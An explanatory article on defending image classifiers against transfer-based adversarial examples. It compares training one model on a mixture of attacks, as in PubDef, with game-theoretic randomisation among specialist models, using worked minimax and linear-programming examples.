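# Adversarial training against a mixture of attacks, and how it compares with equilibrium play

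## Transfer attacks and the terms of the game

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. The developer generates inputs that an attacker might use, labels them correctly, and trains the model on them, often alongside ordinary data. A developer who expects several different attacks can train a separate model for each and pick among the models at random, with probabilities calculated using game theory, or train a single model on a mixture of all the attacks. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tried both on image classifiers. The single model kept over 90% accuracy against each of four attacks, while the best random choice among four separate models had an expected accuracy of 73%.

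### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. For example, a person still sees a cat in an altered picture, but the classifier outputs "truck". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest known cases to 1988 and the first ones against spam filters to 2004. Research on them grew rapidly after 2013, when two groups independently found that an attacker can use a model's gradients to construct such inputs.

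"Slightly" needs a number, and the field calls that number the perturbation budget, written ε. For an original image x and an altered image x_adv, the usual rule is

$$\|x_{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The norm on the left is the largest change to any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, sets the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (tiny images in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). With a budget of 8, the attacker can change a pixel value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108, and can change every pixel by that much at once. Larger budgets soon stop making sense. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half the full range can turn any picture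 into a uniform grey square.

The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works on the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when a model with weights θ gives a low probability to the correct label y. Ordinary training changes the weights to bring the loss down. PGD holds the weights fixed and changes the image to push the loss up (so it is really an ascent, despite the name). At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel by a fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss, and then pulls back any pixel that has strayed outside the budget:

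$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

The symbol Π denotes projection, which pulls the perturbed input back within the budget. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. A pixel that moved in the same direction at every step would change by 14 without the projection, which limits the change to 8.

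PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, so an image with a much higher loss could exist elsewhere within the budget. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture rests on a few images from two small datasets, but it partly explains why PGD is a reasonable attack to train on. PubDef also trains on PGD.

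### Ordinary adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form. The developer looks for weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the maximisation inside the brackets, the attacker looks for the change δ, within the budget, that does the most damage to this model on this image. In the minimisation outside, the developer looks for the weights that make that damage smallest on average. In practice the developer alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the images that PGD produced.

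Each update in this alternation treats the attacker's images as fixed, even though they would shift with the weights, so it isn't obvious that the method should work. Danskin's theorem justifies the shortcut for smooth functions and exact maximisers. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

Adversarial training makes a network more robust but less accurate on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used could reach 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Better methods have not eliminated the loss of clean accuracy. When Sitawarin and colleagues compared the most robust public models with undefended models of matching architecture in 2023, clean accuracy was 85.3% against 96.3% on CIFAR-10 and 63.0%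 against 80.4% on ImageNet. A company that runs an image classifier might well refuse to give up 17 points of clean accuracy to guard against an attacker it may never face.

### What the attacker can see

The attacker in the min-max problem has white-box access, meaning it knows the model's weights and architecture and can therefore compute the gradients. NIST describes this as a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case.

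A query-based attacker doesn't have the model's weights but can submit inputs and observe the outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If they include only the final label, the attacker can still search for the boundary between two classes by trial and error. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

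In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on one model, the source model, and submits it to another, the target model, whose weights the attacker doesn't have. (Much of the literature calls these the "surrogate" and the "victim".) This can work because different models trained on the same task tend to learn overlapping decision boundaries, but the attack is much less effective on the target than on the source. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran a basic iterative attack, a close relative of PGD, on ResNet-50, a standard network. The resulting images fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, but fooled seven other normally trained models between 7.5% and 36.5% of the time. Algorithms built for transfer do far better, and one fooled those seven models between 46.3% and 84.6% of the time.

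The choice of source matters as much as the algorithm. Mądry and colleagues ran seven-step PGD against their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from three positions:

| Where the attacker computed the attack | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|
| On the target itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| On a separately trained copy with the same adversarial training | 64.2% |
| On a copy with ordinary training only | 86.0% |

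In the bottom row, transfer attacks barely reduce accuracy from the network's clean 87.3%, but they do far more damage to undefended models. When Sitawarin and colleagues tested undefended models under the most damaging of a large set of transfer attacks, accuracy was 0% on all three of their datasets.

### Transfer attacks from public models

PubDef defends against one kind of transfer attacker. This attacker downloads public models for the same task and has white-box access to all of them. The attacker cannot train or fine-tune a network, either because no suitable training set is public or because doing so would cost more than the attack could earn. The attacker can send the target one or more adversarial inputs, but cannot run the long series of queries that a query-based attack needs. By default, the defender knows the same public models as the attacker.

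In a summary of *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023), the researchers concede that this attacker is weaker than the ones in the better-known threat models. They justify studying this attacker on grounds of cost and because other security measures address the stronger attacks. Keeping the weights secret stops white-box attacks, and rate limits and monitoring make query-based attacks harder. None of these measures hinders an attacker who prepares an image on a public model and submits it once. The assumption of limited queries suits some uses better than others. The researchers give the examples of authentication and malware detection, where a single failed attempt can expose the attacker. The assumptions exclude an attacker with the money and data to train a private source model.

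A study recounted by NIST gives some outside support to the view that real attackers prefer methods that take little effort. Researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no optimisation. But cropping and masking are not limited by a per-pixel budget, so the evidence supports PubDef's assumption about effort more than its assumption about what an attack looks like.

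Under these rules, the attacker chooses only a source model and an attack algorithm. Each pair is one attack strategy, so *s* public models and *a* known algorithms give *s* × *a* strategies. The full PubDef evaluation uses 24 source models and 11 algorithms, which makes 264 strategies. The smaller experiment behind the 73% figure uses four source models and only PGD, so the attacker has four strategies.

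The white-box attacker can choose from far more altered images than the public-model attacker. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 pixel values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and with a budget of 8, each can take up to 17 whole-number values. That allows roughly 10^3780 altered versions of a single image. The public-model attacker gets one version per attack strategy, apart from the variation added by the random starting point that PGD often uses.

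The restriction has another consequence, this time for training. PubDef's notation for an attack example is

$$x_{adv} = A(S, (x, y))$$

where S is the source model and A the algorithm. The target's weights θ appear nowhere in this expression. In ordinary adversarial training they sit inside the inner maximisation, so every update to the weights makes the previous attack examples stale and the developer has to run PGD again. Against public source models, the developer can compute all the attack examples before training begins, store them, and reuse them for as many models as necessary. Whether a given example fools the target still depends on θ, of course. Changing θ just doesn't change the example.

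### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

Once both sides have a list of options, the contest can be modeled as a two-player zero-sum game. Each player picks an option without seeing the other's pick, and whatever one player gains the other loses. The second player's payoffs are therefore the first player's with the sign reversed, so a single payoff matrix describes the whole game (Etessami, 2026, *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*).

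Suppose a defender has two models, each trained against one of two attacks. The payoff is the defender's accuracy under attack, in per cent, and the numbers are invented:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90 | 30 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 90 |

A pure strategy is the choice of a single row or column. If the defender always uses Model 1, the attacker plays Attack 2 and accuracy is 30%. If the defender always uses Model 2, the attacker plays Attack 1 and accuracy is 50%. So 50% is the most that the defender can guarantee with a pure strategy. If the attacker commits first, the defender answers either attack with the matching model and gets 90%. With pure strategies, accuracy therefore differs by 40 percentage points depending on who commits first.

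A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Let the defender use Model 1 with probability 0.4 and Model 2 with probability 0.6, drawing afresh for each image. Against Attack 1 the expected accuracy is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66. Against Attack 2 it is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 90 = 66. The attacker can't push accuracy below 66%, even knowing the probabilities. The attacker has a matching mixture, Attack 1 with probability 0.6 and Attack 2 with probability 0.4, which holds the defender to 66% whichever model the defender uses. (An even split between the models would have been worse for the defender: Attack 2 would bring accuracy down to 60%.)

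These two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The 66% is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game of this kind has such a value. Let R be a payoff matrix with finitely many rows and columns, p the defender's probabilities over the rows and q the attacker's over the columns. Then

$$\max_p \min_q \; p^\top R\, q \;=\; \min_q \max_p \; p^\top R\, q$$

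On the left, the defender commits to a mixture and the attacker responds to it. On the right, the attacker commits first. The left side can't exceed the right, because responding is never worse than committing. The minimax theorem is the more surprising result that the two sides are equal. Etessami derives it from Nash's later theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium. If v is the defender's payoff at an equilibrium, then no row earns the defender more than v against the attacker's mixture, or the defender would switch to it. Likewise, no column holds the defender below v against the defender's mixture, or the attacker would switch. So the defender can guarantee v and the attacker can prevent the defender from getting more, which means both sides equal v.

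The theorem requires a finite list of options on each side and a payoff that is a weighted average of the matrix entries. In practice, the guarantee also requires that the attacker not know which model will handle the next image, though the attacker may know the probabilities. In the example, an attacker who knew the model in advance would bring the average down to 42%, which is worse than if the defender had used Model 2 every time.

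A defender who faces a known list of transfer attacks can either train a specialist for each attack strategy and randomise among the specialists, or train one model on a weighted mixture of the strategies. With a single model, the defender must also decide which source models and weights to use, and how to test it against attacks outside the training set.

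## Solving the game with one model per attack

In the simple game, the defender trains one specialist model per attack strategy and may only pick one of them or randomise among them. The defender tests every specialist against every attack, then solves the resulting payoff matrix for the best probability of using each specialist. Sitawarin and colleagues treat this as a warm-up for the complex game, in which the defender may choose any model weights.

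### Training and testing the specialists

For attack strategy i, the defender generates an altered version of every training image and looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(T_\theta(x), y) + L(T_\theta(x_{adv,i}), y)\right]$$

Here T_θ is the specialist, and the losses on the clean and altered images count equally. Since the altered images don't depend on θ, this is ordinary training on a dataset that contains each image twice, once clean and once altered.

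The defender then runs every specialist on test images altered by every attack strategy. Entry R_ij of the payoff matrix is the percentage of images that specialist i classifies correctly under attack j. Four attack strategies require four models and 16 entries. The 264 strategies in the full PubDef evaluation would require 264 models and 69,696 entries, so the procedure is practical only for a short list of attacks.

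### The linear program

The defender wants the probabilities p that make the lowest column average as high as possible. This becomes a linear program with the help of one extra variable, v, which stands for the accuracy that the defender can guarantee:

$$\max_{p,\,v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i R_{ij} \ge v \;\text{ for every attack } j, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1, \qquad p_i \ge 0$$

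Each attack contributes one constraint, which requires the average accuracy under that attack to be at least v. The attacker's program is the mirror image, with one constraint per specialist:

$$\min_{q,\,w} \; w \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j R_{ij}\, q_j \le w \;\text{ for every specialist } i, \qquad \sum_j q_j = 1, \qquad q_j \ge 0$$

The two programs are duals, so the best v equals the best w, and that number is the value of the game. Any standard solver handles both.

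Take a game with three attacks and three specialists. The accuracies are invented:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 95 | 35 | 80 |
| Specialist 2 | 55 | 95 | 70 |
| Specialist 3 | 50 | 60 | 95 |

The defender maximises v subject to

$$\begin{aligned} 95p_1 + 55p_2 + 50p_3 &\ge v \\ 35p_1 + 95p_2 + 60p_3 &\ge v \\ 80p_1 + 70p_2 + 95p_3 &\ge v \end{aligned}$$

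The defender's solution is p = (0.4, 0.6, 0), with v = 71. Under this mixture the average accuracy is 71% against Attack 1, 71% against Attack 2 and 74% against Attack 3. The attacker's solution is q = (0.6, 0.4, 0). Against this mixture, Specialists 1 and 2 average 71% and Specialist 3 averages 54%. The defender can guarantee 71% and the attacker can prevent anything higher, so anyone can confirm the solution by computing these averages by hand.

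The defender gives Specialist 3 no probability, even though it scores 95% on its own attack. Attack 3 does little damage to the other two specialists, so the attacker has no reason to use it, and Specialist 3 performs poorly against the other two attacks. Solving the program guarantees the defender considerably more than using the best single specialist, which guarantees 55%, or splitting evenly among all three, which guarantees 63.3%.

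### The 73% equilibrium

Sitawarin and colleagues solved a game of this kind on CIFAR-10, using PGD attacks from four public source models. One source model was trained normally, and the other three were trained for robustness in different ways. Each of the four specialists had high accuracy on the attack it was trained on, and the value of the game was 73.0%.

No single specialist keeps more than 73.0% accuracy under its worst attack, because the linear program's strategies include always using one specialist. The attacker can mix the four sources so that every specialist's accuracy is at most 73.0%. Most of the loss comes from mismatches, when an image computed on one source reaches a specialist trained on another. The equilibrium is optimal only for a defender restricted to these four models, which don't include the mixture-trained model, a single model trained on all four attacks.

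The 73.0% equilibrium is mixed because the defender randomises among specialists and the attacker among sources, although each specialist trained on a single, pure attack strategy. This randomisation differs from training one model on a mixture of attacks. Training weights determine which attacks a model learns from, while the probabilities p determine which finished model handles a given image.

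### What randomising means at deployment

The defender keeps in memory every specialist that has a nonzero probability of being chosen. When an image arrives, the defender draws one specialist according to these probabilities and returns only that specialist's answer. The defender therefore needs memory for several models, but runs only one per image. The same image can get different answers at different times, which may annoy legitimate users.

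Drawing a new model for each submission also helps an attacker who can try again. Suppose that, in the invented game, an image fools Specialist 1 but not Specialist 2. One submission succeeds with probability 0.4, but if the attacker submits the same image three times, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78. A single deterministic model would give the same answer all three times. PubDef's attacker may send more than one input, so the value of the game overstates the protection wherever the attacker can fail without penalty.

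Sometimes there is almost nothing to gain from randomising in the first place. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine transfer attacks across 181 public models. In their game, the defender chooses between a defended and an undefended target, and the attacker chooses between a defended and an undefended source. These were the average error rates on ImageNet:

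| | Undefended source | Defended source |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended target | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| Defended target | 30.0% | 32.3% |

The undefended target is better against only one kind of source, by a point. The optimal mixture for these averages uses it about 8% of the time and lowers the worst-case error from 32.3% to 32.2%. On CIFAR-10, the defended target had the lower average error against both kinds of source, so the defender should always use it. When Fenaux and colleagues also let the attacker pick among the nine attacks, the attacker gained 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10 from learning the defender's choice in advance. A defender should therefore compare the value of the game with the best single row before deciding to randomise.

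### Equilibrium mixtures of existing defences

Randomising gains much more when the models fail on different attacks. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) applied the same calculation to existing defences, so no specialists had to be trained. Its attacker is stronger than PubDef's, because it has white-box access to every defence and the only thing it doesn't know is which one will handle the image.

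The researchers used seven defences on CIFAR-10. Two were versions of Barrage of Random Transforms, which distorts each image at random before classifying it. Two were networks trained with "friendly" adversarial training, which stops each attack once it has succeeded. Two were spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. The last was Trash is Treasure, which runs an attack on one model and gives the resulting image to another model to classify. The attacker could target any one defence, or any pair at once by combining their gradients. The printed matrix covers 49 attacks. For each attack, the researchers made 1,000 adversarial examples, using 800 to fill the matrix and 200 to test the solution.

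| Defence | Worst-case accuracy alone | Equilibrium probability |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet with friendly adversarial training | 45% | 0.365 |
| Spiking network converted from a standard one | 0% | 0.270 |
| Barrage of Random Transforms, five transforms | 17% | 0.236 |
| Spiking network trained directly | 1% | 0.094 |
| Vision transformer with friendly adversarial training | 28.5% | 0.035 |
| Barrage of Random Transforms, one transform | 2.5% | 0 |
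| Trash is Treasure | 1.5% | 0 |

The converted spiking network is useless alone, yet it handles more than a quarter of the images. The attack that reduces its accuracy to 0% leaves the ResNet at 86%, so the attacker can't target the spiking network without leaving the other models mostly accurate. The vision transformer is far better alone but adds little to this group.

Rathbun and colleagues compared the equilibrium with a uniform mixture of the same defences. They also let the defender draw a group of models that vote. In the version with detection, the defender rejects an image as adversarial if no label gets more votes than every other, and a rejected attack counts as a failure for the attacker. The table gives worst-case accuracy over all the attacks, for the group size at which the equilibrium did best:

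| | Equilibrium | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one model per image | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| CIFAR-10, voting | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-10, voting with detection | 82.3% | 71.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, one model per image | 22.4% | 18.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, voting | 24.5% | 16.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, voting with detection | 57.4% | 49.4% |

The rows with one model per image match the simple game most closely, and there the equilibrium was ahead by four to five points. That is only eight to ten of the 200 test images, but the equilibrium was ahead on both datasets, at every group size and under every voting rule, so the direction of the result is fairly secure. When the defender drew one model per image, the equilibrium's clean accuracy was about three points lower on CIFAR-10 but higher on Tiny ImageNet.

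In the CIFAR-10 matrix, the uniform mixture does worst, at 51.6%, against the attack computed on the vision transformer. That attack brings the transformer down to 28.5% and Trash is Treasure, which also contains a vision transformer, to 28%. The uniform mixture sends two sevenths of all images to these two defences, while the equilibrium sends them 3.5%.

Almost all the computing time went into running the defences on the attack examples. The CIFAR-10 calculation took 2.9 hours on a desktop computer, including five minutes to evaluate the possible groups and solve the matrix. The attacker's linear program in the appendix needs correcting before reuse because it contains the defender's accuracies instead of the attacker's success rates.

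### A stronger defence and a stronger attacker

A longer version of the study added a much better defence. Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, included a Wide ResNet whose adversarial training used extra images from a generative model. Alone, it kept 70% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The researchers scored each defence by the average of its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack:

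| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best single defence | 83.15 | 47.25 |
| Best uniform mixture | 77.25 | 45.10 |
| Best equilibrium mixture (with detection) | 88.55 | 56.60 |

The uniform mixture did worse than always using the best single defence. When one model is clearly stronger than the rest, a uniform mixture sends most images to weaker models. The equilibrium mixture in the table also uses detection, which the uniform one does not, so the gap between them overstates the effect of the probabilities. With the same voting rule on Tiny ImageNet, the equilibrium mixture scored 49.30 and the uniform mixture scored 45.10.

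Mahmood and colleagues then considered an attacker who picks the best attack separately for each image. The value of the matrix game is no guarantee against this attacker, because every entry in the matrix is already an average over images. In the new problem the defender minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_k \left[1 - \sum_j p_j R^{(i)}_{kj}\right]$$

where R^(i)_kj is the probability that defence j classifies image i correctly under attack k. For each image, the expression in brackets is the chance that attack k succeeds, and the attacker takes the largest. Each of these chances is linear in p, so the maximum is convex, and a gradient method can still find good probabilities.

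The stronger attacker lowered every score. On CIFAR-10, the best uniform mixture fell to 57.55 and the best optimised mixture, again with detection, fell to 76. On Tiny ImageNet, the corresponding scores were 38.05 and 46.75. There, the uniform mixture beat every optimised mixture that lacked detection. Part of that reversal may be because the optimisation counts only accuracy under attack, while the score also includes clean accuracy. PubDef's attacker would find it harder to choose image by image, because it can't run its candidate images on copies of the specialists.

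This is not a reason to avoid uniform weights when training a single model. If a weak finished model is chosen with probability one seventh, it receives a seventh of the images and will get many of them wrong. Giving an attack a weight of one seventh in the training loss instead changes what the single model learns, and that model handles every image.

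## Why one model trained on all attacks can do better

In the complex game, the defender may give the model any weights. A payoff matrix would need a row for every setting of the weights, so the linear program is no longer practical. Sitawarin and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker picks an attack strategy at random with known probabilities, and they trained one model to do as well as possible against that attacker.

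### The mixture loss

The weights of this model solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\, L(f_\theta(x_{adv,i}), y)\right]$$

Here f_θ is the model, n is the number of attack strategies, x_adv,i is the image altered by strategy i, and π_i is the weight on that strategy. The weights π sum to 1, so the altered images together count as much as the clean ones, as they do in a specialist's loss. If one attack gets all the weight, the formula becomes the specialist's loss.

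Sitawarin and colleagues trained a model on the four attacks from the specialists' game, weighted equally. Its accuracy under the four attacks was 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%. An attacker who knows these numbers will always use the second attack, which succeeds 9.6% of the time. Against the specialists' equilibrium, which has a value of 73.0%, the attacker succeeds 27.0% of the time.

Equal weights make the average loss low, but the average can be low even when the model does very badly against one attack. With only four attacks, a low average still limits how bad the worst result can be. The four error rates add up to 22.7%, so even if every error had fallen under a single attack, accuracy under that attack would have been 77.3%, still above 73.0%. With 264 attacks, the same reasoning would require an average error of about 0.1%, so the defender has to look at the worst attack directly.

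### An extra row in the matrix

The specialists' equilibrium is optimal only for a defender restricted to the four rows of their matrix. The mixture-trained model is a fifth row, so the 17-point gap is consistent with the minimax theorem.

An extra row can't lower the value of the game, because the defender can always give it a probability of zero and play the old equilibrium. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, use this fact to prove that their game-solving algorithm never gets worse from one round to the next. If P is the defender's old set of mixed strategies and P′ is a larger set that contains it, then

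$$\max_{p \in P} \min_q \; p^\top R\, q \;\le\; \max_{p \in P'} \min_q \; p^\top R\, q$$

A defender who uses the mixture-trained model for every image is guaranteed at least the lowest accuracy in the model's row. This strategy beats the specialists' equilibrium exactly when that accuracy exceeds the value of the specialists' game. It does here, because the model's lowest accuracy is 90.4% and the value of the game is 73.0%.

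A model that fails this test can still be worth adding. The invented game with three specialists from the previous section has a value of 71%. Suppose the defender adds a model with accuracies of 85%, 65% and 85% under Attacks 1, 2 and 3. Alone, it guarantees only 65%. But if the defender uses it with probability 2/3 and Specialist 2 with probability 1/3, average accuracy is 75% against Attacks 1 and 2 and 80% against Attack 3. The new model helps because it averages 77% against the attacker's old equilibrium mixture (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 65), so that mixture no longer holds the defender to 71%.

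An extra column has the opposite effect. A new attack can lower the defender's value or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

### Two attacks and one adjustable weight

A model with a single weight t is simple enough to work out in full. Suppose that its loss is t² under Attack 1 and 4(t − 1)² under Attack 2, and ignore clean images. The specialist for Attack 1 is t = 0, and the specialist for Attack 2 is t = 1. Their losses are:

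| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist t = 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Specialist t = 1 | 1 | 0 |

These are losses, so the defender now wants low numbers. If the defender uses t = 0 with probability p, the expected loss is 1 − p under Attack 1 and 4p under Attack 2. The specialists' equilibrium is at p = 0.2, where both losses are 0.80.

Uniform training minimises the average of the two losses, ½t² + 2(t − 1)². The derivative is t + 4(t − 1), which is zero at t = 0.8. That model has a loss of 0.64 under Attack 1 and 0.16 under Attack 2, so its worst loss is 0.64, which is lower than either specialist's worst loss.

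The model at t = 0.8 is still far from the best single model. It overprotects against Attack 2, and lowering t would reduce the loss under Attack 1 while slightly raising the loss under Attack 2. The worst loss is smallest where the two losses are equal, so t² = 4(t − 1)², which gives t = 2/3. Both losses are then 4/9, or about 0.444. Training with a weight of 2/3 on Attack 1, instead of 1/2, would have produced this model.

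| Defender's choice | Loss under Attack 1 | Loss under Attack 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists at equilibrium | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Uniform training, t = 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Best single model, t = 2/3 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 |

Real networks show the same gap between a good average and a good worst case. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) found that averaging over attack types doesn't necessarily minimise the worst-case error and can lead to unexpected trade-offs. So the 17-point win over the specialists isn't evidence that weights of 1/4 were the right ones.

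### Why a compromise can beat a random choice

The example works because both loss curves are convex, meaning that they bend upwards. Jensen's inequality says that for a convex loss ℓ, weights θ_i and probabilities p_i,

$$\ell\left(\sum_i p_i \theta_i\right) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i\, \ell(\theta_i)$$

The left side is the loss of one model whose weights are the average of the specialists' weights. The right side is the expected loss from drawing a specialist at random. At equilibrium, the defender in the example uses t = 0 with probability 0.2 and t = 1 with probability 0.8, so the average weight is 0.8. Uniform training happens to give the same weight. The averaged model has losses of 0.64 and 0.16 on the two attacks, while the random choice has an expected loss of 0.80 on each.

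For these curves, the difference equals the variance of the random weight (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16) times the steepness of the curve. Randomising therefore adds 0.16 to the loss under Attack 1 and 0.64 under Attack 2. A defender who randomises incurs the losses of both extremes, while a model halfway between them may handle either attack tolerably well.

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, and averaging the weights of two separately trained networks often produces a useless one. Jensen's inequality therefore shows how a compromise can do better, but it doesn't prove that one will for an image classifier. Mixture training searches the space of weights for a model that handles all the attacks, rather than averaging finished specialists. A network with tens of millions of weights is flexible enough that such a model could plausibly exist. Training a specialist doesn't favor that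 model, because the specialist's loss includes only one attack.

Convexity does hold for the network's output, because the usual training loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, which is a convex function of that probability. If the defender averages the specialists' predicted probabilities, the loss on any given image can't exceed the expected loss from drawing one specialist at random. But averaging can still lower accuracy. Suppose there are two classes, and two specialists give the correct label probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. A random draw is right half the time, while the averaged model gives the correct label a probability of 0.35 and is always wrong on this image, even though its loss is lower (1.05 against 1.41).

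### Limits of the comparison

The comparison between 90.4% and 73.0% comes from a single four-by-four matrix for CIFAR-10, without error bars. With 10,000 test images, sampling error would be about 0.3 points for the mixture-trained model. Variation between training runs also looks modest. Elsewhere in the paper, Sitawarin and colleagues give accuracy on the training attacks as 90.3%, and their conference slides give 92%. Neither source of variation could account for a 17-point gap. A different set of four source models might change the gap more, but there is no second matrix to check.

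Sitawarin and colleagues also tested mixture training against all 264 attack strategies and found a worst-case accuracy of 88.6%, but they never solved the specialists' game on this wider set. The argument about extra columns still gives an upper bound. If the PGD settings match, the 264 strategies include the original four, so the same four specialists can't have a value above 73.0%. A separate test gives a rough lower bound. In it, they trained models against one source each, and two of the four kept over 55% accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 attacks. The four specialists would probably land between 55% and 73%, well short of 88.6%. A defender with many more specialists might do better, but the researchers didn't run that experiment, which would take a lot of computation.

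Other experiments also show that a single model can learn to resist several attacks better than a specialist does. *Mutual Adversarial Training* (2021) used specialists as teachers for one general model. When the attacker could choose among three types of perturbation for each image, the general model kept 48.0% accuracy, more than the models trained on one type alone. However, this result compares it with individual specialists, not with their equilibrium.

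#### A vote among the specialists

Sitawarin and colleagues didn't try the most obvious alternative, which is a vote. A defender who already has four specialists could run all of them on every image and combine their answers, using four times as much computation per image.

The value of the specialists' game gives only a loose bound on how accurate a vote would be. At equilibrium, a randomly drawn specialist is wrong at most 27.0% of the time under each attack. A vote that weights the specialists by their equilibrium probabilities can be wrong only on images where the mistaken specialists hold at least half the weight. These can be at most 54% of the images, because otherwise the random draw would be wrong more than 27.0% of the time. The vote's accuracy is therefore at least 46%, and it would be 100% if the mistakes were spread so that no image had half the weight against it. The vote would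 have to be tested to find its actual accuracy within this range.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) contains a more general result of this kind. The defender fixes a set of random draws in advance and takes their majority vote. If the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of attacks, then with high probability the vote's loss is closely related to the original loss. In practice, a vote can do better than the random draw, as it did in the games Rathbun and colleagues solved.

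But a vote can also reduce robustness. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) constructs a case in which averaging two models' outputs is less robust than using either model alone. It also proves that a random choice among models is never less robust than the worst of them.

#### Training on the attacker's equilibrium mixture

Solving the specialists' game also gives the attacker's best mixture of the four attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues weighted the attacks equally in training, but they could have trained a model on that mixture instead. McAleer and colleagues describe an established algorithm, double oracle, that repeats this step. In each round, it solves the current matrix, finds the best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, and adds that response to the matrix.

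In the example with one weight, the attacker's equilibrium mixture against the two specialists is 0.8 on Attack 1 and 0.2 on Attack 2. If only the defender adds strategies, the first two rounds go as follows:

| Round | New model | Its worst loss alone | Equilibrium loss after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.80 |
| 1 | t = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.571 |
| 2 | t = 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.471 |

Used alone, the first new model does worse than both the specialists' equilibrium and the model produced by uniform training. It helps only as one of several models to choose from at random. By the second round, the equilibrium loss is close to 0.444, the loss of the best single model. So training once on the attacker's equilibrium weights would not necessarily have improved on PubDef's 90.4%, but a few rounds might have.

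The defender's value can't fall during this process while the list of attacks stays fixed. McAleer and colleagues warn that this guarantee fails when both players add strategies. In their example, the total the players could gain by exploiting each other's strategies rises from 2 to 4 in one round. A defender would face the same problem whenever someone published a new source model.

### When the advantage should vanish

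Theorists appear to disagree about whether a defender ever needs to randomise. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proved that in its version of the game, a randomised classifier can beat any deterministic one. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proved that with two classes, for any randomised classifier there is a deterministic one at least as robust.

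In the second proof, a defender who chooses at random among finitely many models gives an image the label "1" with some probability h. The defender can instead fix a threshold α and answer "1" whenever h is above α, which is a weighted vote among the models. The random choice's error under attack equals the average error of these threshold classifiers over all α between 0 and 1, so at least one of them does no worse than the random choice.

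The proof assumes that the attacker picks the worst alteration for each image, that there are only two classes, and that the defender's model can represent the vote; without these conditions, a single model can lose.

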